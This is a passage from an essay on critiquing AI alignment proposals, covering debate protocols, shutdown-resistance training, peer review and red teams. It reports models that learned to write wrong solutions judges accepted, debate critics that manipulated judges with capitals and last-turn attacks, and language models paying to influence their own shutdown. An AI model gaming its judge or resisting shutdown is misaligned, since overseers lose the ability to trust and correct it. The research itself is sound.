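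In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can predict that exactly one step is false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a step and challenges the 99% as too low. If the step is true, the prover gains 0.01, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.99. The average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. A prover that cannot locate the flaw therefore gains nothing on average from hiding it. The general theorem is that for any prover, some estimator with not much more computing power can stop it from profiting on average from wrong answers.

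The guarantee for honest provers requires two further assumptions. The prover must know the answers to all the smaller claims, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

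A sound argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100. A dishonest estimator can reject it by claiming that exactly one step is false, which puts each estimate off by 0.01, so an honest prover can win only 0.01 by objecting. Now suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and 80 out of 120 do. About 20 of the 80, or one in four, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. An estimator that rejects the claim must be off by about 0.25 on each of the 80 studies, so the honest prover can win about 0.25 by objecting.

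The new rules therefore work better for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence than for chains of proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the new protocol for the rest. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. This is safe, but a judge will reject some answers that both debaters know are correct.

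The theorem also has two practical limitations. First, the bound on the estimator's computing power grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims in each split. With 100 claims at once that is 2³⁰⁰, so the prover has to split an argument into only a few claims at a time. Second, the proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one by a procedure that nobody can run, because every step uses the true answers. Training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

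The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became co-authors. One forum reader was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and that the title promised too much. The paper's abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

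Theorists have since worked on the method's costs and limits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the stability condition, which matches an existing mathematical measure of how easily a function's output changes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of points the judge needs to look at grows only logarithmically with the question's size. This saves the judge's time but does not help a debater who can't find the flaw.

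### What happened when models trained on debate

Human trials cannot show how training changes a debater, because training reinforces whatever habits win over a huge number of games. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

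When one copy of the model wrote solutions and the judge only scored them, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy rose and stayed up. It peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but it matters more that accuracy stayed up, because on questions without known answers developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

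In a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton described critiques that pointed out real mistakes but also used bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. In early runs without a length limit, the critic won almost every time and accuracy collapsed. The team then limited critiques to 150 words, which may also have kept out some good objections.

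A separate project, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift* (July 2026), found the same tactic in debates between copies of Qwen3-30B, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. As the researchers expected, accuracy ended up between that of a model trained without a critic and that of a model trained on the correct answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The researchers warned that they had run each version only once and had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the comparison.

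Other results from 2026 suggest that whether debate helps depends on details of the setting. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* studies choosing the best of many attempts instead of training. Where fooling the judge was a problem, more rounds of debate made the judge harder to fool, but improving the critic along with the solver made no measurable difference. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

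The two mathematics experiments provide little evidence about the 2020 objection, because the judge saw each solution in full and the solver had no need to break it into a huge number of claims that nobody could check. The experiments instead tested whether a critic can stop a model from learning to fool its judge, and the answer was a qualified yes.

### Training agents not to resist shutdown

Harms's proposal is motivated by the worry that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned this worry into a theorem. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the theorem has six assumptions, including that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Under these assumptions, agents that think they can do more good by staying on will prevent shutdown, and those that think switching off would do more good will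 cause it.

An agent that was exactly indifferent would do neither, but a small improvement to either option would end its indifference. Suppose an agent collects coins and is indifferent between stopping early with five and stopping late with nine. If someone adds one coin to the late option, the agent will prefer it and may resist an early shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposed an agent that has no preference between the two options, with or without the extra coin. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. The agent would prefer ten coins to nine for the same stopping time, but would have no preference between stopping times.

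Wentworth and Lorell objected that an agent with incomplete preferences would choose badly. It might swap nine coins late for five coins early, since it has no preference between them, and then swap those for eight coins late, ending up with an outcome it likes less than the one it started with. Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with theorems showing that such agents can avoid these losses if they follow a suitable rule for making choices over time.

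The theorems answered the objection as stated, but a reader then asked whether the rule would undo the benefit. The agent might settle on one plan at the start, then act as though it had complete preferences and stop anyone who tried to change whether the button gets pressed. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* restated the problem from the critics' side. Thornley agreed that the behaviour people want requires preferences that at least appear incomplete from the agent's choices, and was optimistic about overcoming the remaining difficulties.

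In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and several co-authors tested whether such an agent could be trained, using simple agents that move around a grid. The agent plays a series of rounds, choosing how long each one lasts, and earns less each time it repeats a length. If the discount were 10%, three long rounds in a row would earn 100%, 90% and 81% of the normal reward. To do well, the agent has to vary the length at random and still pursue its goal as well as it can within each length, and the agents learned to do both.

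Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated this with larger networks and with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The networks pursued their goals 11% or 18% more effectively than ones trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. The team then put the language models in an unfamiliar situation where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened:

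| Measure | Qwen, without and with the training | Llama, without and with the training |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

The second row looks like a near-complete success, because a model that always takes its most likely option would almost never interfere with its shutdown. But developers usually let language models pick among options according to their probabilities, in which case Qwen would still interfere about three times in ten (first row).

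These experiments tested the objection that nobody could train such agents, or that they would be useless, and for small systems the results supported Thornley. They also gave some evidence that the training carries over to a new situation. They could not test whether a much more capable agent would settle on a plan and defend it, because an 8-billion-parameter model answering short prompts has little opportunity to do so. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem* had asked what such an agent would do if it could build a successor, and none of the reported results address that question. The same commenter argued that if developers could make an AI care about very unlikely hypothetical cases, as the proposal seemed to need, they would have simpler ways to make it safe. That objection is about whether the proposal is worth pursuing, so no result about shutdown rates could answer it.

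### From an objection to a test

The mathematics experiments did not settle whether models in training learn to hide flaws in long arguments. To find out, an author and a critic first need to isolate the premise they disagree about. They could choose the premise that a model can learn good probabilities for claims it cannot check, rather than the overly broad claim that "debate will fail." Prover-estimator debate depends on this premise, and a critic of the method can reasonably doubt it.

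The researchers then need the smallest setting in which that premise could fail. They must know where the flaw is, and the models must be unable to find it. Large numbers would work, because a researcher can multiply two secret primes and ask the debaters whether the product is prime. The test should also include sound arguments of the same length, because otherwise a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

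Before running the test, the author and the critic should write down what each result would mean. For example, they might agree that the premise has failed in this setting if judges accept more than a fifth of the false arguments, or reject more than half of the sound ones that meet the stability condition. They should also agree on what would make the test uninformative, such as a model that cannot follow the rules of the game. They can also design the whole study together.

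Researchers who test a proposal experimentally benefit from checking its parts separately. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models on prover-estimator debate about long reading passages, and the models learned almost nothing. They then recommended measuring how reliable the judge's verdicts are, training the estimator alone until its probabilities are good, and only then letting the prover and estimator compete. If training still failed after these checks, that would suggest a problem with the debate game itself.

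The author should then restate the proposal to include whatever condition the result exposed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues now say that their method needs stable arguments, which gives critics a new premise to examine. Thornley's forum post on incomplete preferences opens with a notice that a later version has replaced it, so readers know which version to criticise.

### Small models and idealised games

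The most common mistake is to treat a result about a small model or an idealised game as an answer about far more capable systems. Guan and Hou used models with between one and eight billion parameters, kept the debates shallow to save computing power, and did not test obfuscated arguments. They still wrote that the failures they saw were structural and not a matter of scale. In their sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the larger one, and the estimator's guesses stayed near 50%. Models this weak were not really playing the game, so their failure is poor evidence about models that could play it. Guan and Hou say that they have not refuted the method.

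Favorable results are just as easy to overgeneralize. The 2018 theorem holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, and for two years the hope that real debaters could do something similar rested mostly on analogy. The shutdown results come from models that would have struggled to resist shutdown if they had tried. A more capable system might behave the same way, or it might recognize the test and act differently when the stakes are real.

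Running the same experiment with models of several sizes shows whether an effect grows or shrinks with size, but the trend can break. Elasky and colleagues found that debate stops helping when the judge is too weak, so a result from one pair of models may not hold for a pair with a larger gap in ability. Kenton and colleagues tried a weaker judge and found that an extra round of debate made up for it. But their standard judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own, whereas the people judging a superhuman system might not be able to solve any.

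## Hiring reviewers and red teams

Gillen and Harwood checked the resampling theorem because they wanted to use it, but Harms's formula had no such users. An author who does not want to depend on volunteers can appoint reviewers, who judge finished work, or a red team, which looks for faults before anyone relies on the work. These critics have at least agreed to read the work, but experiments at medical journals suggest that they miss most of its faults.

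### What ordinary review catches

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned an average of two weaknesses. Only 10% found four or more, and 16% found none. Requiring some reviewers to sign their reports did not change how many weaknesses they found, and neither did hiding from some of them who had written the paper.

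In a larger version published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three reports of medical trials. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 major errors.

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If each of three reviewers independently had a one-in-three chance of noticing any given error, together they would find about 70% of the errors. But some errors are much easier to see than others. Reviewers in Schroter's study most often noticed a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments, so a second and third reviewer would often have repeated the first. An editor probably gains more from reviewers with different skills than from extra reviewers of the same kind.

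The figures may understate what reviewers can do, because a reviewer who has found two fatal faults can already recommend rejection and has little reason to look for a third. However, training reviewers has not helped much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although results varied between the trials. In the one trial that measured time, reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper with or without training. Gillen and Harwood took about 20 hours to find the flaw in the resampling proof.

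### Paying for faults

Most journals don't pay reviewers, and those that do rarely pay them for what they find. In 2020 the psychologists Nicholas Coles, Daniël Lakens and several colleagues tried paying for findings in their Red Team Challenge. Five people with different expertise received $200 each to look for faults in a study by Coles before he published it. The organisers would also give $100 to charity for every critical problem the team found. The five reported about a hundred possible problems, and a researcher outside the team judged 18 of them critical.

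ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, has applied the idea to published research since 2024. It offers bounties for mistakes in influential papers, much as software companies have long paid outsiders to report security faults. A reviewer can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper and up to 2,500 more for errors found, with the largest bonus for an error that should lead to a retraction. Authors receive 250 francs for taking part and another 250 if the reviewer finds no serious error. The project set out to check 100 papers in four years on a budget of 250,000 francs, or 2,500 per paper. Its first published check, of a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, found only minor errors.

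ERROR checks a paper only if its authors agree, partly because the reviewers need access to the data and code. Authors who suspect a serious mistake in their paper have a good reason to refuse, so the papers ERROR checks are probably better than average.

Both projects deal mainly with empirical claims, where an arbiter can rerun an analysis to see whether the answer changes. An arbiter for a conceptual claim would have to decide whether an objection is strong enough to count as a fault, which is often what the author and the critic disagree about. In the ELK contest, ARC avoided some of this difficulty by paying the builders and supplying the counterexamples itself.

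### Assigned critics and sincere ones

An organisation can also tell one of its own people to argue against a plan. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions to a problem than groups with any of three versions of the devil's advocate. They also found that hearing a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

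A 2002 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar when groups had to choose what to read before making a business decision. Groups whose members disagreed from the start were less inclined to pick only articles that supported their preference. Appointing a devil's advocate also helped, but not as much.

These experiments measured what people thought of or chose to read after a short discussion, not whether a critic found a real error. For a formal claim, the critic's sincerity hardly matters. Gillen and Harwood believed the resampling theorem and still refuted it, with numbers anyone could check. With a conceptual claim, nothing forces the author to take an argument seriously, and a critic who is only playing a part is easier to dismiss. An author who wants a red team for such a claim should therefore look for people who already reject it.

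### Open attack in cryptography

Cryptographers invite everyone to attack their designs. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for encryption and signature schemes that a quantum computer could not break. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. The teams published their designs, and for several years both the teams and outsiders tried to break them. In early 2022 Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, with a weekend of computing on a laptop.

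Two researchers broke SIKE a few months later. SIKE was a way for two people to agree on a secret key, based on a method from 2011. Each person's secret is a path from one elliptic curve to another, and finding the path from its two ends alone still appears to be very hard. But to arrive at the same key, each person also has to publish where their path takes certain points. Specialists had studied this extra information for a decade without finding a way to use it against the full scheme. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in the competition for another round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that used the extra points and a 1997 theorem about gluing elliptic curves together. It recovered a key from the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers accepted that the scheme was insecure and told people not to use it.

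Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version of SIKE, and Castryck and Decru's attack did so in minutes. No editor had appointed them as reviewers. The theorem they needed was older than SIKE, but an editor choosing reviewers in 2017 could hardly have known that it would matter.

The dispute ended quickly because NIST had specified in advance what SIKE had to withstand. Breaking the smallest version was supposed to take about as much work as finding a 128-bit key by trial and error, which no computer can do. The target was a finished design that anyone could run, and a critic only had to produce the key. An alignment proposal is often for a system nobody has built. If a critic trains a small model that deceives its developers, the author can reply that the proposal was for a different system. Demonstrating the failure on the intended system might be impossible today and dangerous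 later. To give critics a target like SIKE, an author would have to publish a working system and state how much effort it should take to make it misbehave.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), finished a draft report on whether AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The report assesses a risk and does not propose a method for making AI safe, but its argument has been reviewed more thoroughly than any other conceptual argument in the field.

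Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform people at important tasks. The second is that people will have strong incentives to build them, and the third is that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. The fourth is that some of these systems will seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will continue until nearly everyone has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%.

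Open Philanthropy sent Carlsmith's draft report to outside reviewers with a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asked them to summarise the argument in their own words, say what was unconvincing, and give their own probability for each premise. Carlsmith would see their answers, except for anything they sent privately to a colleague of his. He published the reviews, with his replies inserted, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). Counting two that he added later, ten of the reviews are signed and two are anonymous. An economist also reviewed the report but declined to have the review published.

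In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. This table gives their combined answers and those of the reviewers whose probabilities fit the six premises, in percent:

| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Hard to make safe | Major failures | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
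|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Joe Carlsmith (author) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
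| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares, whose answers did not fit the six premises, put the overall risk above 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's figure.

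The table is more useful than the overall numbers because it shows where two people disagree. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but Wallace doubted that such systems would be possible by 2070, while the engineer was almost sure they would be and expected people to correct them before they did much harm. The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about 108 times Garfinkel's. A factor of 5 comes from the third premise, how hard it is to make the systems safe, about 3 from whether failures would lead to a permanent loss of power, and 2.6 from whether the systems will be possible in time. The rest comes from the other three premises. To narrow their disagreement, the two could start with the third premise and set aside the premise about incentives.

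Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, compared with his direct estimate of 65%, and the superforecasters' multiply to 0.2%, compared with 1%. Several reviewers thought that multiplying answers leads to low estimates. People may not raise their later probabilities enough when they assume that the earlier premises are true, or may avoid numbers close to 100%, and multiplying six answers compounds the error. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called the report clear and well reasoned but its estimate much too low. The later questionnaire asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the risk directly. The reviewers had therefore improved the survey, although they hadn't persuaded each other.

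Carlsmith also conceded smaller points. Garfinkel observed that an advanced AI might be more like a company with many separate parts than a single mind. The danger might then come from how the parts interact, and research on training a single network would matter less. Carlsmith called this point important and useful. Garfinkel also asked whether humanity would have lost power in a world run by computer copies of human brains. Carlsmith thought this was partly an edge case for the report's definitions.

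An effect on the conclusion is harder to find. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report. Seven of the ten reviewers whose answers appeared in 2021 had given figures below 5%, so he moved away from most of them. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters had changed his view only somewhat. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower. He also thought the last premise was largely a matter of ethics, on which a forecasting record counts for little. The twelve reviewers and 21 forecasters had shown precisely where the disagreement lay, but it remained about as large as before.

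### The 2021 trial reviews

Open Philanthropy could choose reviewers who knew the subject. In 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret tried the opposite on the Alignment Forum. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, they wanted to see what peer review for the field might look like, including whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work.

Their first subject was a post in which Kokotajlo asked what existing methods could do with a trillion times as much computing power as developers had in 2020, and described five ways to use it that might produce an AI that transforms the world. Shimi objected in *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* that the argument mattered only if developers could get that much computing power soon, which the post had not shown. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.

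Kokotajlo replied that the post did not assume this and that he did not believe it. The argument concerned Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance that a trillion-fold increase or less would be enough. Someone who raised this to 80% after reading the five scenarios would have to spread the extra 30 points over smaller increases, including some that developers could reach within a few years.

In the comments under Shimi's review, one of the reviewers admitted misreading the post but kept a version of the objection. The reviewer asked why showing how to make something with a trillion dollars should make anyone more confident that it could be made with a million.

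Another participant supported this with an example of two coin tosses. You score 1 if the first coin is heads, 2 if it is tails and the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Suppose you learn that the second coin is heads, which rules out a score of 3. Scores of 1 and 2 are now equally likely, because the second coin has no bearing on the first. Sharing out the lost 25% in proportion would wrongly give 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for 2. Similarly, learning that a trillion-fold increase would be enough may not change the probability for a small increase. Kokotajlo thought this made a fair amount of sense, but still believed that some of the probability should go to small increases.

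The comments made more progress than the review had. Shimi had admitted that none of the three reviewers had studied Cotra's forecast in detail, though Kokotajlo's argument depended on it. The misreading was still circulating when LessWrong held a retrospective on posts from 2021. A reader submitted the review, and one of the organisers conceded that its central objection did not describe the post fairly. Sending Kokotajlo the summary before publication would probably have prevented this. Open Philanthropy prevented such misreadings with a questionnaire that made reviewers restate Carlsmith's argument to him.

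The second trial review, by Perret, covered Abram Demski's research agenda, in which he proposes that AI systems learn human norms even though no source of feedback on those norms is fully reliable. Demski gave language as an example of a skill with a correct standard that nobody can write down. Perret objected that language has no single standard, since journalists and novelists follow different rules. Perret also found some terms undefined and suggested moving a technical part to a separate post. These comments would make the agenda easier to follow but do little to help a reader decide whether it would work.

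### Paying people to argue against the funder

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that would inform its views on AI. Entrants had to address the chance that AI would match human abilities by 2043, or the chance that people would lose control of such AI with catastrophic results. The contest followed one by the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who moved its published probabilities past stated thresholds. The fund put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 15% if human-level AI arrives by 2070. It would have paid the largest prize for an argument that moved this estimate below 3% or above 75%. The fund collapsed with its parent company before it could award the main prizes.

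Open Philanthropy set no thresholds, and its judges chose six winners. Three economists won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for an essay on interest rates. They argued that rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to cause either rapid growth or extinction, because people would see less reason to save. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn, the sudden jump in ability that Soares expects.

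Most of the winning essays argued that the risk was lower, or further away, than Open Philanthropy's staff tended to think, so the judges were willing to pay people who disagreed with them. The judges said they did not endorse everything in the winning essays and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The prizes therefore don't show that anyone at Open Philanthropy changed their mind. The Future Fund's thresholds would have shown such a change, but they gave the judges a financial reason not to make one. A funder could avoid both problems by paying for quality and separately publishing its probabilities before and after reading the entries.

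### Paid reviews at ODYSSEY

ILIAD, a conference series for mathematical and conceptual alignment research, began with unpaid reviews. It randomly assigned two papers to each author who had submitted one. In a post on lessons from the first proceedings, ILIAD (2025) reported that people often reviewed work outside their expertise and that nine papers took more than eight months to publish.

For the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 to the reviewer who wrote a "reviewer abstract". The editor judged quality, and the pay did not depend on whether a review was favourable. This cost about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors' replies after the conference, so the conference deadline may have motivated them as much as the money did.

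A reviewer abstract appears beside the author's own and summarizes the paper's contents and weaknesses. In one ODYSSEY paper, Aryeh Brill modelled how an AI system divides a fixed capacity between general skills and knowledge of particular tasks. Brill's abstract reported that general capabilities appear abruptly once the system is large enough. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, wrote that the model describes only the best possible division and leaves out learning, and that the paper did not explain why the jump occurs. A reader interested in how real networks develop can use these criticisms to decide how much weight to give the result.

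Few authors and reviewers quarrelled over these abstracts, though the organisers had expected disputes. The organisers had told reviewers to describe specific problems instead of calling a paper weak, which gave authors something definite to correct.

### The Alignment Journal

ODYSSEY was a trial for the Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected authors to submit papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal had published nothing when it sent the invitations, so ODYSSEY remains the main evidence on how the journal's methods work.

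The journal publishes theoretical and conceptual research. A paper's claim should still be significant without any particular model or dataset, and the editors welcome conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong". They want more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work, and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. Gillen and Harwood's counterexample and their unsuccessful proofs would both be in scope. The editors reject benchmark papers without review, as well as research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Many alignment proposals begin as agendas of this kind, so they will still depend on forum comments when they are easiest to change.

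Papers under review appear on the journal's homepage, where anyone can volunteer to review one. Editors decide which volunteers to accept, and plan to invite at most one reviewer whom the author suggested. This could bring in people like Gillen and Harwood without obliging the author to answer everyone with an opinion.

Under the Alignment Journal's draft rules, authors do not know who the reviewers are during the review, and the discussion is private. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default, along with the reviewer abstract. Authors who cannot agree to the abstract's wording can withdraw the paper. If the editors reject a paper, its authors may publish the discussion, and reviewers may publish their own comments, but neither has to. The most damaging reviews will often concern rejected papers, so readers may never see them. Someone who later finds a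 rejected proposal on a forum could then spend time rediscovering an objection that its author has already read.

The draft pay scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page. An excellent review doubles this base, each week before the four-week deadline adds $100, and writing the reviewer abstract adds $300. For a 20-page paper, the amounts are:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
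|---|---|---|
| Base: $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | – | $500 |
| Speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The pay scale rewards care more than speed. A reviewer who takes three extra weeks to turn a standard review of this paper into an excellent one loses $300 but gains $500. For 20 hours of work, a reviewer would earn $30 an hour for a standard review handed in a week early and $75 an hour for an excellent one with the abstract.

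However, the page count excludes appendices, where authors often put their proofs, so reviewers would earn nothing extra for the pages most likely to contain an error like the one in the resampling theorem. The managing editors expect to adjust the scale and have said they will drop payments if these do more harm than good. Some of the people best qualified to review alignment research, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, cannot accept the money. The journal intends to let them direct it to a charity, but expects this to motivate them less.

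### Terms to agree before hiring critics

An author who picks the critics will tend to pick people who share the assumptions that most need checking. Leaving the choice to a funder or an editor helps only if that person knows who disagrees. Carlsmith's employer managed this well by including both Soares, who thought catastrophe likely, and Thorstad, who thought it almost impossible. For a smaller proposal, the author could ask a known opponent to name one of the reviewers. Random assignment avoids favouritism, but ILIAD found that it often produces a reviewer who cannot judge the work.

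Critics should also know before they start whether they may publish. A junior researcher may be franker in private about the work of someone who could later hire them, and some of Carlsmith's reviewers were willing to appear only anonymously. But nobody else can tell whether the author dealt with a review that stays private. *The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2026) describes an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research, mainly in economics and policy, and publishes their evaluations. For an alignment proposal, a reasonable arrangement would be to publish every review by a fixed date, let the reviewer decide whether to sign it, and allow the author to correct factual mistakes first.

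Paying for each fault encourages critics to report many small ones. Most of the problems that Coles's red team reported were not critical, and somebody had to read them all. Paying only for serious faults discourages padding, but a critic who works for a week and finds nothing goes unpaid, even though a careful search that finds no fault is useful evidence. ERROR pays a fee for the check and a bonus that depends on severity, which deals with both problems where an arbiter can judge severity. For a conceptual claim, the author could instead list in advance the premises the proposal depends on, and pay the bonus only for an objection to one of those.

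The remaining term is whether the author has to answer. A journal can refuse to publish until the author responds, but a forum author can ignore even a paid review. Carlsmith answered his reviewers in the same documents, so readers can see which points he accepted. An author who hires a red team could promise to answer each serious objection in writing within a month, saying whether the proposal will change and, if not, which step of the objection is wrong. With such a promise, Kokotajlo's reviewers would have learned within days that they were arguing against something he did not believe, though Soares and Thorstad would still have disagreed as much as before.

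## Designing a test together with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, an author and a critic choose the question, the measure and the standard of success together, before either knows the result. Reviewers usually see a study after its author has made these choices alone. A critic who dislikes the result can then object to any of them, and the author can rarely show that a different choice would have given the same answer.

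Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented designing a test with an opponent as a new way to conduct a scientific debate and suggested a protocol for it. Four months later, the journal's *Erratum* (2001) said that the method was good but not new. In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had got opposite results on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. They designed experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as go-between, and traced most of the difference to their instructions. Erez had assigned goals curtly, while Latham had explained the reasons for them.

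### From a dispute to a joint paper

The two sides first agree on a question. Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about a mistake people make in judging probability. In the standard example, people read about Linda, who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig claimed that people stop making this mistake when the question is about numbers, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, but Kahneman doubted it.

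Each side then commits to predictions. Hertwig thought people might understand "bank tellers and feminists" as all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, a larger group. If so, the phrases "who are feminists" and "and are feminists" should both remove the mistake. Kahneman expected the first phrase to work but not the second, so only the second could show who was right about the wording. Under the protocol, each side also says beforehand which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret a result it did not expect. The arbiter writes down the answers so nobody can misremember them.

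Next, the two sides design the test. Under the protocol, they should expect the first study to be inconclusive, and each side may propose a follow-up, because people notice a study's weaknesses most easily when they dislike its results. A neutral arbiter, in this case Barbara Mellers, settles disagreements about the design and keeps the data. If one side withdraws, the arbiter may publish with the other.

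Finally, everyone signs the same paper, which states their shared conclusions, and each side can add its own discussion. Hertwig and Kahneman needed that option because they accepted the same results but interpreted them differently. Asking about numbers did not remove the mistake by itself, whichever phrase they used. With Hertwig's phrases the mistake disappeared, but only after the researchers removed the unrelated items around the question.

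### Four collaborations with different endings

Kahneman's later collaboration on money and happiness ended in agreement. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit among 33,391 working adults who recorded their feelings on their phones at random moments. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed the phone data together and published the result in 2023. Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness stopped rising at about $100,000. Among the rest it kept rising, and it rose fastest among the happiest.

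Both sides agreed on why their earlier results had differed. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions, which most people answered positively, so their measure could detect unhappiness but not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had averaged over everyone, which hid the levelling-off among the unhappy. Each side had been right about some of the people, which made the dispute easier to settle than most.

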